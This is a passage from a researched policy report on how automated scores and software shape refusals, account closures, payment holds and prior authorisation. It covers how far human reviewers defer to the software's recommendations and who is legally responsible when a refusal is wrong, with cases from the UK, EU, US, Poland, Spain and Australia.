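Customers can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about a financial company's decision to file a marker, once the company has responded or missed its deadline. The service cannot hear complaints against Cifas itself. It can tell the company how to put things right, and the company must comply if the customer accepts an ombudsman's final decision. The ombudsman can therefore have the marker reversed if the decision comes in time.

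Customers may struggle to use that route if they do not know what they are accused of. In one case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, Mrs A said that she could not provide evidence because she did not know why the company had applied the marker. The ombudsman reduces this difficulty by asking the company to justify the marker. A bank has to supply any fraud reports from other banks, recordings of its calls with the customer and records of how the disputed payments were authorised. The ombudsman also expects the bank to explain why it thinks the customer took part in a fraud rather than being an innocent party. But Mrs A had to make a formal complaint before anyone would test the company's evidence.

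### Mastercard's list of terminated merchants

Businesses that take card payments face a similar system with fewer ways to challenge an entry. A business needs an acquirer, which is a bank or payment company that processes card payments for merchants. Mastercard's *MATCH Pro* describes a database of merchants whose acquirers have ended the relationship for one of a set of reasons, including fraud. Mastercard requires acquirers to use it. An acquirer adds a qualifying merchant and its main owners within five days of deciding to drop them, and all other acquirers can see the entry at once. (Stripe's *Terminated merchant files*, from a large payment company, gives a shorter deadline of one business day.)

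Before signing up a merchant, an acquirer searches the past five years of entries in Mastercard's list for exact matches and similar-sounding names. If another acquirer lists the merchant later, Mastercard emails any acquirer whose earlier search now shows a possible match. Mastercard has announced that it will add a risk score for new merchants from 15 October 2026.

Mastercard presents the database as information for acquirers to judge for themselves, but Stripe says that most payment processors automatically reject listed businesses and owners. An entry by one company can therefore lead many others to reject the business, just as a cautionary result from Fannie Mae's software led to rejection under another lender's rules. Starting a new company may not help, because the entry also covers the owners.

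A merchant can be listed for excessive chargebacks without intending any wrong. A chargeback is a card payment that a bank reverses after a customer disputes it. Stripe gives the example of a business with 125 Mastercard sales in a month and six chargebacks worth $6,250. The business exceeds both thresholds for excessive chargebacks, 1% of sales and $5,000. An acquirer that then drops the business must list it, even if the business later wins all six disputes.

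Only the acquirer that made the entry can remove it, and only if it listed the merchant by mistake, or listed the merchant for poor card-data security and has confirmed that the merchant now meets the standard. A merchant does not qualify for removal just by bringing its chargebacks under control. Visa's equivalent database also keeps entries for five years, and merchants cannot appeal to Visa directly.

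Mastercard does not assess the accuracy of the entries, according to *High-Risk Merchant Lists and MATCH*, a help page from the payment company Paystand. If a merchant does not know who listed it, Mastercard will tell it about the listing, according to Stripe, but the merchant must still persuade the acquirer to remove the entry. If the acquirer refuses, the merchant can look for a processor willing to make an exception, consider a lawsuit or wait for the entry to expire.

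The rules also give acquirers a reason to list merchants when in doubt. Acquirers can be fined for failing to list a merchant when the rules require it. When Mastercard investigates a merchant for illegal or brand-damaging sales, its *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires an acquirer that has dropped the merchant to confirm that it added the merchant to the database.

### When staff may not give reasons

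Sometimes bank staff know why a payment has stopped but would break the law by telling the customer. "Tipping off" means alerting someone to a report or an investigation about them. In the UK, bank staff commit an offence if they reveal that the bank has reported a suspicion of money laundering and the disclosure is likely to harm an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. US law forbids a bank from telling anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported the transaction as suspicious, and EU law has a similar ban.

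Suppose a bank has reported the woman's transfer because a large sum arrived from abroad in an account with little history. Her old payslips might explain the money, but she does not know that its origin is the problem. She might send her passport instead, thinking the bank doubts her identity. She also cannot tell whether staff are not legally allowed to explain, have chosen not to, or have not yet reached her case.

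In the English case *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, HSBC delayed several transfers for a wealthy customer, Jayesh Shah, in 2006 and 2007 while it reported its suspicions and waited for consent. It told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations. Shah sued for losses of more than $300 million, claiming that the delays had led the authorities in Zimbabwe to act against his assets there. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that he could require the bank to prove that it had genuinely suspected money laundering. In 2012 the High Court accepted the bank's evidence and dismissed his claim. Shah could test the bank's suspicion only through years of litigation that most people could not afford, and long after releasing the transfers would have helped him.

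Tipping-off law prohibits only some explanations. A reviewer trying to clear a sanctions match can ask for a date of birth, and a bank can ask where money came from as part of its ordinary checks. The law also does not prevent an acquirer from telling a merchant that its chargebacks were too high. But if a bank reports a customer and then closes the account because of the same suspicion, an honest explanation of the closure could reveal the report.

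### The case for secrecy and holds

A money launderer who learns of a report can move the money, destroy documents or warn others. Secrecy also protects the employee who made the report from retaliation. If banks revealed exactly which patterns trigger an alert, criminals could learn to avoid them.

Holding a payment has a more direct benefit, since money is much harder to recover once it has left the bank. A fraudster can move it through several accounts in minutes. A hold may even protect the customer who objects to it, for example if a caller has tricked them into sending their savings to a "safe account".

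These are good reasons to stop some payments and keep some investigations secret for a time, but their strength depends on how long the hold lasts. In the queue example, the bank holds about 50 legitimate payments for every illicit one it catches. That may be reasonable when each hold lasts ten minutes. When the queue has grown to six days, the software catches no more illicit payments, but the holds do far more harm to everyone else. The case for secrecy is also weak where there is no investigation to protect, as with a five-year listing for excessive chargebacks under public rules.

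### Limits on account closures and holds

A bank may decide to close a customer's account instead of investigating repeated alerts. In the UK, the rules changed on 28 April 2026. Under HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a payment provider that ends an open-ended contract must normally give 90 days' notice. It must also explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) says the previous rules required two months' notice and no explanation.

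The new rules apply only to contracts made on or after that date, so someone who has banked with the same company for twenty years may not benefit. Providers and larger business customers can also agree not to apply them.

The exceptions cover many of the closures that begin with an alert. A provider need not send any notice if it cannot complete its legally required checks on a customer, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account for serious crime. An earlier draft required reasonable belief, a higher standard, but HM Treasury lowered it after financial companies said it would be too hard to meet. The duty to explain also gives way to any conflicting legal duty, such as the ban on tipping off. The rules therefore help customers whom a bank drops for commercial reasons much more than those it wrongly suspects of laundering money. They make a closure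 easier to challenge but do not give anyone a new power to reverse it.

Since October 2024, a UK bank with reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding its customer has been able to delay an outgoing domestic payment for up to four business days after receiving the instruction. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information would help, unless doing so would be unlawful. Consent procedures for suspected money laundering have separate, much longer time limits, as described earlier.

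The EU has removed one source of holds on instant euro transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. Since January 2025, banks that offer them have had to check at least once a day whether any of their customers are under EU financial sanctions, and may not repeat that check on the sender and recipient during an instant transfer. Each bank relies on the other to have checked its own customers. The Wolfsberg Group similarly argues that screening every domestic payment may add little when all the banks follow the same rules. But the EU rule does not cover every sanctions list or suspicions of money laundering.

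A new EU regulation covering those suspicions will apply from July 2027. It will allow, but not require, a bank that has reported a suspicious transaction to carry it out after three working days if the bank has assessed the risk and the authorities have not told it otherwise. EU law already requires banks to offer basic accounts to people living legally in the EU. For many closures of these accounts, banks must give two months' notice and a reason, with exceptions for illegal use and national security.

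The US has focused more on why banks close accounts than on what they tell customers. An August 2025 executive order directed bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused or dropped customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Federal law had no general notice period for account closures and no general duty to explain them, and the order added neither. US rules do limit how long banks can hold deposited cheques. A bank that extends a hold because it doubts a cheque will clear must normally tell the customer why and when the money will be available.

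## What human reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

The staff who clear bank alerts, review loan applications and handle benefit claims are often allowed to disagree with the software, but they seldom do. This may be partly because the software is usually right, but reviewers also confirm outputs that they would have rejected if they had judged the case on their own.

### Why reviewers agree

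Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from an AI tool. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. In the published results (Dratsch et al., 2023), very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

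Reviewers may also lack time or information. A reviewer with a target of 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to read the software's reasons but perhaps not to phone an employer about a payslip. And if the screen shows only the data the software used, the reviewer has little basis for disagreeing. A loan officer who sees the returning emigrant's thin credit file but not her foreign payslips could honestly reach the same conclusion as the software.

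Then there is blame. If a loan officer confirms a wrongful refusal, the bank will probably never learn that the applicant would have repaid. If the officer overrides the software and the borrower defaults, the file names the person who approved the loan. Let p be the probability, in the officer's own estimate, that the refusal is wrong. Let G be the credit the officer gets for a good override and B the blame for a bad one. An officer who thinks only of self-protection overrides the refusal when

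pG > (1 − p)B

If B is 20 times G, p must exceed 20/21, or about 95%, so an officer who is 90% sure the software made a mistake would still confirm the refusal.

The EDPS describes the same fear and adds that reviewers may feel unqualified to challenge a system that works on specialised data. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is in effect making the decisions.

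### Job counsellors in Poland

Poland's job centres are an unusually well-documented case. From 2014 to 2019, software sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. It calculated a score from 24 items. Eight were already on file, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview. About a third of people fell into the third profile, and most job centres had almost nothing to offer them. They could not appeal against the classification.

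Counsellors could change a profile, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that they did so in only 0.58% of cases in an early evaluation. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew how to override the software and almost never did. They could confirm a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, and an on-screen message reminded them that the system recorded every change. The share of changed profiles stayed below 4% for as long as the system ran.

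Counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. According to ministry data, the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, attributes the low override rate mostly to this lack of time. It adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Practice varied with the culture of the local office. In many offices the computer's result was effectively the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment.

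Two later studies also consider causes other than psychology. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, partly because of policy and the way their offices worked. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on such staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. If that is right, training counsellors to resist automation bias would leave much of the problem unsolved.

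The ministry's guidance may also have narrowed the use of overrides. In it, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between an unemployed person's attitude and answers. This treats the override much more as a defence against dishonest claimants than as a way to correct the software.

The 0.58% figure also does not include the judgements that counsellors made while entering data. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 answers to choose from, but homelessness was not among them. One counsellor entered "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address and "lack of job-seeking skills" if it was personal hygiene. Some counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. So human judgement could shape the result without any recorded override, and it did not always help the person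 concerned.

### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates the woman's level of risk, which determines what protection she gets. Officers can raise the level by hand. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reports that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

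Eticas audited the system from outside, by reverse engineering, after the interior ministry did not take up its offers of a free internal audit. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) cautions that the 95% figure rests on limited data. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the ministry rejected the whole audit because it relied on 31 interviews, when there had been more than five million risk assessments since 2007. This is a fair objection to broad conclusions about women's experiences, but it matters less for the 95% figure, which describes what police did with the scores.

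The ministry could settle the question by publishing its own data. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that as of 2024 the ministry had not released comprehensive figures on how well VioGén works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* quotes a researcher who says there are no good answers about how officers use the tool. A death after a low or medium score does not show whether the officer should have recognised the danger, or how often officers catch scores that are too low.

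### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt, Australia's 2015–2019 scheme to recover welfare overpayments, removed much of the human review. The welfare agency compared the income people reported every fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Before the scheme, staff investigated a discrepancy, for example by asking an employer for payslips. From 2016, the agency used an online system to ask the recipient to explain it. If the recipient did not supply enough evidence, the system could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

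Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. His annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The averaging makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which he claimed benefits and reported no income. He therefore appears to owe money, although everything he reported was true.

A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have found no mistake, because the fault was in the method. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at the agency, recognised the fault and warned senior management in 2017, but the scheme continued. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The next year it promised to refund about A$721 million for some 470,000 debts. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, concluded in 2023 that the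 scheme was neither fair nor legal. A caseworker who cancelled individual debts could not have fixed the scheme, because the system would have kept producing new ones.

### Telling real agreement from nominal review

Spanish police overrode the software in 5% of cases, several times the share in Poland. This does not show that they were more independent, because the right number of overrides depends on how often the software is wrong. If a system makes almost no mistakes, careful reviewers will almost never override it.

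Two invented agencies show the problem. Each handles 10,000 cases, and reviewers at both override 2% of the outputs.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the software | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers override | 180 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 20 | 180 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 40 | 1,160 |

Reviewers at Agency A catch 90% of the software's mistakes. Reviewers at Agency B catch 2%, the same share they would catch by choosing cases at random. Agency B's reviewers also overturn 180 correct outputs, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without them.

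To tell the two apart, an agency needs to know how often reviewers override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. It can draw a random sample of finished cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software, and have experienced staff decide them again without seeing the recommendation. It can also plant test cases with known errors among the real ones. Even a test with 50 planted errors is useful. If reviewers catch 40 of them, their true rate probably lies between about 67% and 89%, which is enough to rule out Agency B's 2%. Reviewers should not know which cases are tests, and the agency has to make sure that no test result affects a real person.

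In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally tested whether staff would follow mistaken recommendations. The software sometimes miscalculated the risk scores it showed to staff who screen calls about possible child neglect. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although the screen did not indicate the error. The staff evidently used other information they had about the families.

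More recent evidence from child welfare also suggests that staff do not simply defer. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they departed from a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and to particular risk factors. A single override rate would not show this pattern. The transcripts do not show whether the caseworkers were right, and the researchers' word "rationalized" suggests that the caseworkers may have come up with some of their reasons after deciding.

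Accuracy does not convincingly explain the low override rate in Poland. Internal documents show that ministry officials tuned the scoring to divide the unemployed into planned proportions, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, rather than basing the profiles on a statistical analysis of people's needs or their chances of finding work. Counsellors therefore had little reason to think that the score contained information they lacked, and the short interviews left them little time to form their own view. In Spain, the 95% figure is compatible with a good system, deferential officers, or some of each.

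### Experiments with planted errors and biased advice

An experiment can control when the software is wrong, which is hard to do in a working agency. In two papers from 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how criminal defendants or loan applicants would behave. The workers predicted better with an algorithm than without it, but generally worse than the algorithm alone. They also struggled to recognise when its predictions were unreliable. Green later used such findings to argue against policies that rely on human oversight. But the participants were not judges or loan officers, and they had only short written profiles.

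The EU's Joint Research Centre addressed the first of these weaknesses in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI system programmed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

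Discrimination is hard for a reviewer to detect because it shows up as a pattern across many applicants, and any single recommendation can look reasonable. A reviewer might do better with an error that is visible in one file, such as a missing payslip. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to detect bias, but weaker evidence about whether they can correct an ordinary wrongful refusal.

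Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how doctors handle visible errors in advice from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their randomised trial involved 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and for half of the doctors the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Newer models have since overtaken the one used, GPT-4o, but the trial is mainly evidence about doctors, since the researchers planted the errors. Better models should make fewer mistakes, which might be even harder to notice because they occur less often.

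### Lending studies for and against discretion

Lenders can observe who repays, which makes it easier to judge whether human discretion helped. The results go both ways.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a randomised trial among companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit, in which only some could adjust a machine-learning platform's recommendations. The companies with discretion had better credit outcomes. This is plausible if they had information about their customers that the platform lacked.

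By contrast, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found in a randomised comparison of car loans that those approved by an algorithm earned about 10% more profit than those approved by human underwriters, and defaulted less often. The algorithm's advantage was greater for complex loans, which counts against the common view that humans should handle the difficult cases.

Discretion can also do harm when staff have a reason to misuse it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied more than 240,000 loan applications at a large European bank that rewarded its loan officers for volume. The officers could not override the bank's rating, but they entered the data behind it. When an application failed, they were more likely to try again with different figures, and loans that passed after several attempts defaulted more often. The Polish counsellors also influenced scores through the data they entered. Fannie Mae's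 warning about excessive resubmissions addresses much the same risk.

Whether discretion helps seems to depend on what information reviewers have that the software lacks, and on what their employer rewards. But these studies mostly measure how approved loans turned out. They provide much less evidence about applicants whom a lender wrongly refused, because nobody can observe whether someone would have repaid a loan they never got.

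### Who reaches the clinician in prior authorisation

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Typically a doctor's office submits a request with the patient's records, and software compares it with the insurer's criteria. If the request clearly meets them, the software may approve it within minutes. Otherwise it goes to a nurse or doctor working for the insurer, who can approve it, ask for more information or refuse it.

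Insurers say this arrangement keeps AI out of refusals. In July 2026 Wayne DeVeydt, the chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group, told reporters that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*.

In the same article, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners accepts that this is technically true, but argues that the software determines which requests enter the "denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, so it has an interest in fewer refusals, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. The software approves 800 and sends 200 to clinicians, who refuse 50. Clinicians made every refusal, but only the 200 requests the software sent them could be refused, and a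 quarter of those were. If some of the 200 were as good as the requests the software approved, they faced delay and possible refusal only because of how the software sorted them.

The sorting may also influence the clinician. Sutter does not accuse doctors of bias, but she notes that they no longer see a random sample of requests. A reviewer who knows that the software found a problem with every case might start out looking for a reason to refuse, but a reviewer with fewer cases could also give each one more time. Sutter asks insurers to publish approval rates, refusal rates and turnaround times separately for requests that the software sends to clinicians and those it does not. These figures would help, although the two groups are bound to differ because the software selected them. For a fairer comparison, an insurer could also send clinicians a random sample of the requests that its software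 would have approved, without saying which they are.

Fast approvals are a real benefit. Ensemble and a national insurer are testing a system in which nobody on either side handles the request. Sutter says the system returns answers within an hour and succeeds 92% of the time, though so far only for radiology.

However, a clinician can sign a refusal after very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The claims were for payment after treatment, not for prior authorisation. Cigna disputed the account and said that the process sped up payment for routine tests. Still, 1.2 seconds seems too short for anyone to judge a medical case independently. Some US states now require a clinician to make or review refusals, but this requirement alone does not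 guarantee that the clinician will spend more time on each case.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare, in which the US government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has used prior authorisation much less than private insurers have. That changed for some treatments in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers 13 services in six states, and private contractors use AI to help assess the requests. The contractors began accepting requests on 5 January for treatment from 15 January, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

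A provider, such as a clinic, can skip prior authorisation, but a contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss each resubmission with a clinician.

#### How the contractors earn money

The contractors receive a share of the savings from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS bases the payment for refusing a request on the average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region. It then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the contractor's work. A contractor gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment and bears the cost of handling resubmissions. It gets nothing for a refusal that is overturned on resubmission or appeal.

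The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme and has published about 1,000 pages of them. EFF points out that a low quality score reduces a contractor's payments by only 5% to 10%. However, the reduction applies to payments for correct refusals as well as wrongful ones.

Suppose, ignoring the cost of handling requests, that a contractor earns $400 for each refusal and correctly refuses 1,000 requests, for $400,000. If 40 wrongful refusals also stand, it earns $416,000, but a 10% reduction leaves it with $374,400, less than it would have earned by being accurate. If 200 stand, it earns $480,000 and keeps $432,000 after the reduction, so it profits from the wrongful refusals. With a maximum reduction of 10%, this happens once the wrongful refusals that stand exceed about 11% of the correct ones. Beyond that point, the deterrent has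 to come from CMS's other powers, which include audits, withholding payment and expelling a contractor.

It therefore matters how many wrongful refusals stand. Resubmitting a request takes staff time, and a small clinic may give up. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a formal appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the treatment and submitted a claim, or after a refusal in pre-payment review. If the doctor will not take the financial risk of treating first, the patient cannot appeal. The firm also notes that refusals by earlier Medicare auditors working for contingency fees led to a large backlog of appeals.

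#### Early results

In Texas, contractors approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, by health insurance researchers at Georgetown University. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests they reviewed, or about 58%. If software was mainly responsible for the first stage, the physicians did much more than confirm its output, because they thought Medicare should cover most of the requests it had stopped.

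Private Medicare plans often approve more than 90% of requests, but they cover different treatments, and WISeR targets services that CMS considers prone to waste. The Texas figures also come from one state over a short period and do not show whether the remaining 16% of refusals were correct.

The records that EFF obtained show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. In Ohio, the contractor Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, so early approvals there may not be evidence of how well anyone reviewed the cases.

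Delays may have done as much harm as refusals. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but the programme's own status reports show that contractors missed that limit for many requests, and one went unanswered for 83 days. Providers in Ohio who chose to fill in a feedback form described patients in pain while they waited for spinal procedures. The University of Washington's medical system reported in April that answers took 15 to 20 days on average, compared with one day for urgent requests and three for routine ones before the programme. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for steroid injections. These figures come from Senator Cantwell's office, which opposes the programme.

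The programme is still small. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, the health policy research organisation KFF expects a modest effect in the first year because relatively few patients use the services involved. Skin substitutes, which doctors use to treat wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on these services. A bill in Congress would end the programme.

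CMS has also begun to exempt providers with good records. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* says that providers with an average approval rate of at least 80% learned on 1 June 2026 that they would be exempt for a year. This spares them paperwork, but it will make later results harder to interpret. If half of all requests come from providers with a 90% approval rate and half from providers with a 60% rate, the overall rate is 75%. Once the first group is exempt, the overall rate falls to 60%, even if the software and the clinicians treat the remaining requests as before.

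## Who is legally responsible for a wrongful refusal

When several organisations share control of a refusal, the law can stop them from all blaming one another by holding the deployer responsible for the whole decision, including the parts it bought from others. This gives the applicant one organisation to pursue. Alternatively, the law can extend responsibility to the vendor, which knows how the software works, if its score or software largely determined the result.

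### Holding the deployer responsible

A dispute over an Air Canada fare is a simple example of the first approach. The airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. Montgomery recounts that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the tools it offers its customers.

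US banking regulators take the same view of vendors. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies issued joint guidance that a bank remains as responsible for obeying the law when it hires a vendor as when it does the work itself. The agencies say a bank should investigate the vendor before signing a contract, monitor it afterwards and plan for the end of the relationship. They also suggest contract terms that give the bank access to the vendor's data and the right to audit the vendor. So the bank in the loan example could not excuse a breach of lending law by blaming the software company's formula.

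The guidance lacks the force of law and gives applicants no right to sue. The regulators accept that a bank may have little bargaining power, which is likely when a small bank buys from a dominant score company. The guidance also covers only banks, but non-bank lenders make most US home-purchase loans.

### The duty to give specific reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed its internal standards or scored too low. The lender has these duties even if a vendor calculated the score.

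But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. Under the official commentary, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the reasons given must be factors the system actually scored. So the woman's notice could truthfully list her thin credit file and leave out her foreign earnings, which the software never considered. She would learn why her score was low, but not that the bank had failed to apply its own policy.

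The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, told lenders in a 2022 circular that an AI model's complexity does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned them not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if that reason was inaccurate or too vague.

In May 2025 the CFPB announced that it was withdrawing many of its guidance documents (CFPB, 2025), and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May. *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final. The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and the regulation. An applicant can still argue that using an opaque model does not excuse a failure to give reasons,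 but she can no longer cite the circulars as current CFPB guidance.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

A larger change followed in 2026, when Regulation B stopped recognising disparate-impact liability, also called the effects test. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral but disproportionately harmed a protected group could make a lender liable, even if the lender intended no discrimination. The lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

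Suppose the bank refuses many immigrants who meet its policy because its system has no field for foreign earnings. Under the effects test, an immigrant could have argued that the omission discriminated by national origin, even though nobody at the bank intended it. The bank would have struggled to name a business need for ignoring income that its policy counts.

The CFPB's final rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* removes the effects test. The amended regulation states that the Act does not provide for that test. The agency published the rule on 22 April 2026, and the changes take effect 90 days later, on 21 July. A lender still discriminates if it uses a neutral criterion as a deliberate proxy for a protected characteristic.

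The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent interpretation. The CFPB maintains that the old rule did not match the statute's wording. Fair-housing advocates have asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the new rule. In the meantime, anyone who sues under the Act on this theory must persuade a court to reject the agency's reading.

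The Fair Housing Act still allows such claims over mortgages, and some states' laws allow them over other loans too. An immigrant refused a mortgage therefore has a federal claim that an immigrant refused a car loan by the same software may lack. NCLC also notes that the rule did not change the duty to give reasons.

### Who answers for the credit file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes the lender responsible for the decision and the credit bureau responsible for the file. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report must name the bureau that supplied it. It must also tell her that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

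The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the company that reported the entry must investigate too. The bureau must correct or delete an entry that is wrong or that it cannot verify. If the applicant asks, it must also notify lenders that received the report in the previous six months. Disputing an entry with the bureau is sensible when the file contains somebody else's default, because one correction helps with every lender who uses that bureau.

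However, the Act does not require a lender to reopen the application after a correction. The woman who worked abroad has no error to dispute, since her file is thin but accurate, and the bureau has no duty to collect her foreign credit history. The bureau and the lender can both meet all their obligations while the refusal stands. In May 2025, the CFPB also withdrew circulars on how bureaus should investigate disputes and on how the Act applies to algorithmic scores in hiring.

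### SCHUFA and the company behind the score

The Court of Justice of the European Union extended responsibility to a vendor in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A bank refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and delete the entries she considered wrong.

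SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act on her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden.

Her case depended on Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically, so the dispute was about whether producing a score is itself a "decision" or only preparation for the bank's decision.

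The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That degree of reliance would meet the test.

A contrary ruling would have left a gap in people's right under the GDPR to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. OQ could have asked SCHUFA for this information, but SCHUFA could have replied that it had made no decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the score was calculated. The Court placed the duty to provide the information on the company that has it. Its later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment deals with how much such a company must explain.

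The test is imprecise. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, it clearly draws strongly on the score. If it refuses 60 of them after studying their income and debts, it is much less certain that it does. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another, and the score company may not know how each customer uses it. Even if a clerk at the bank signs the refusal, the score may still count as the decision, because the clerk may also draw strongly on it.

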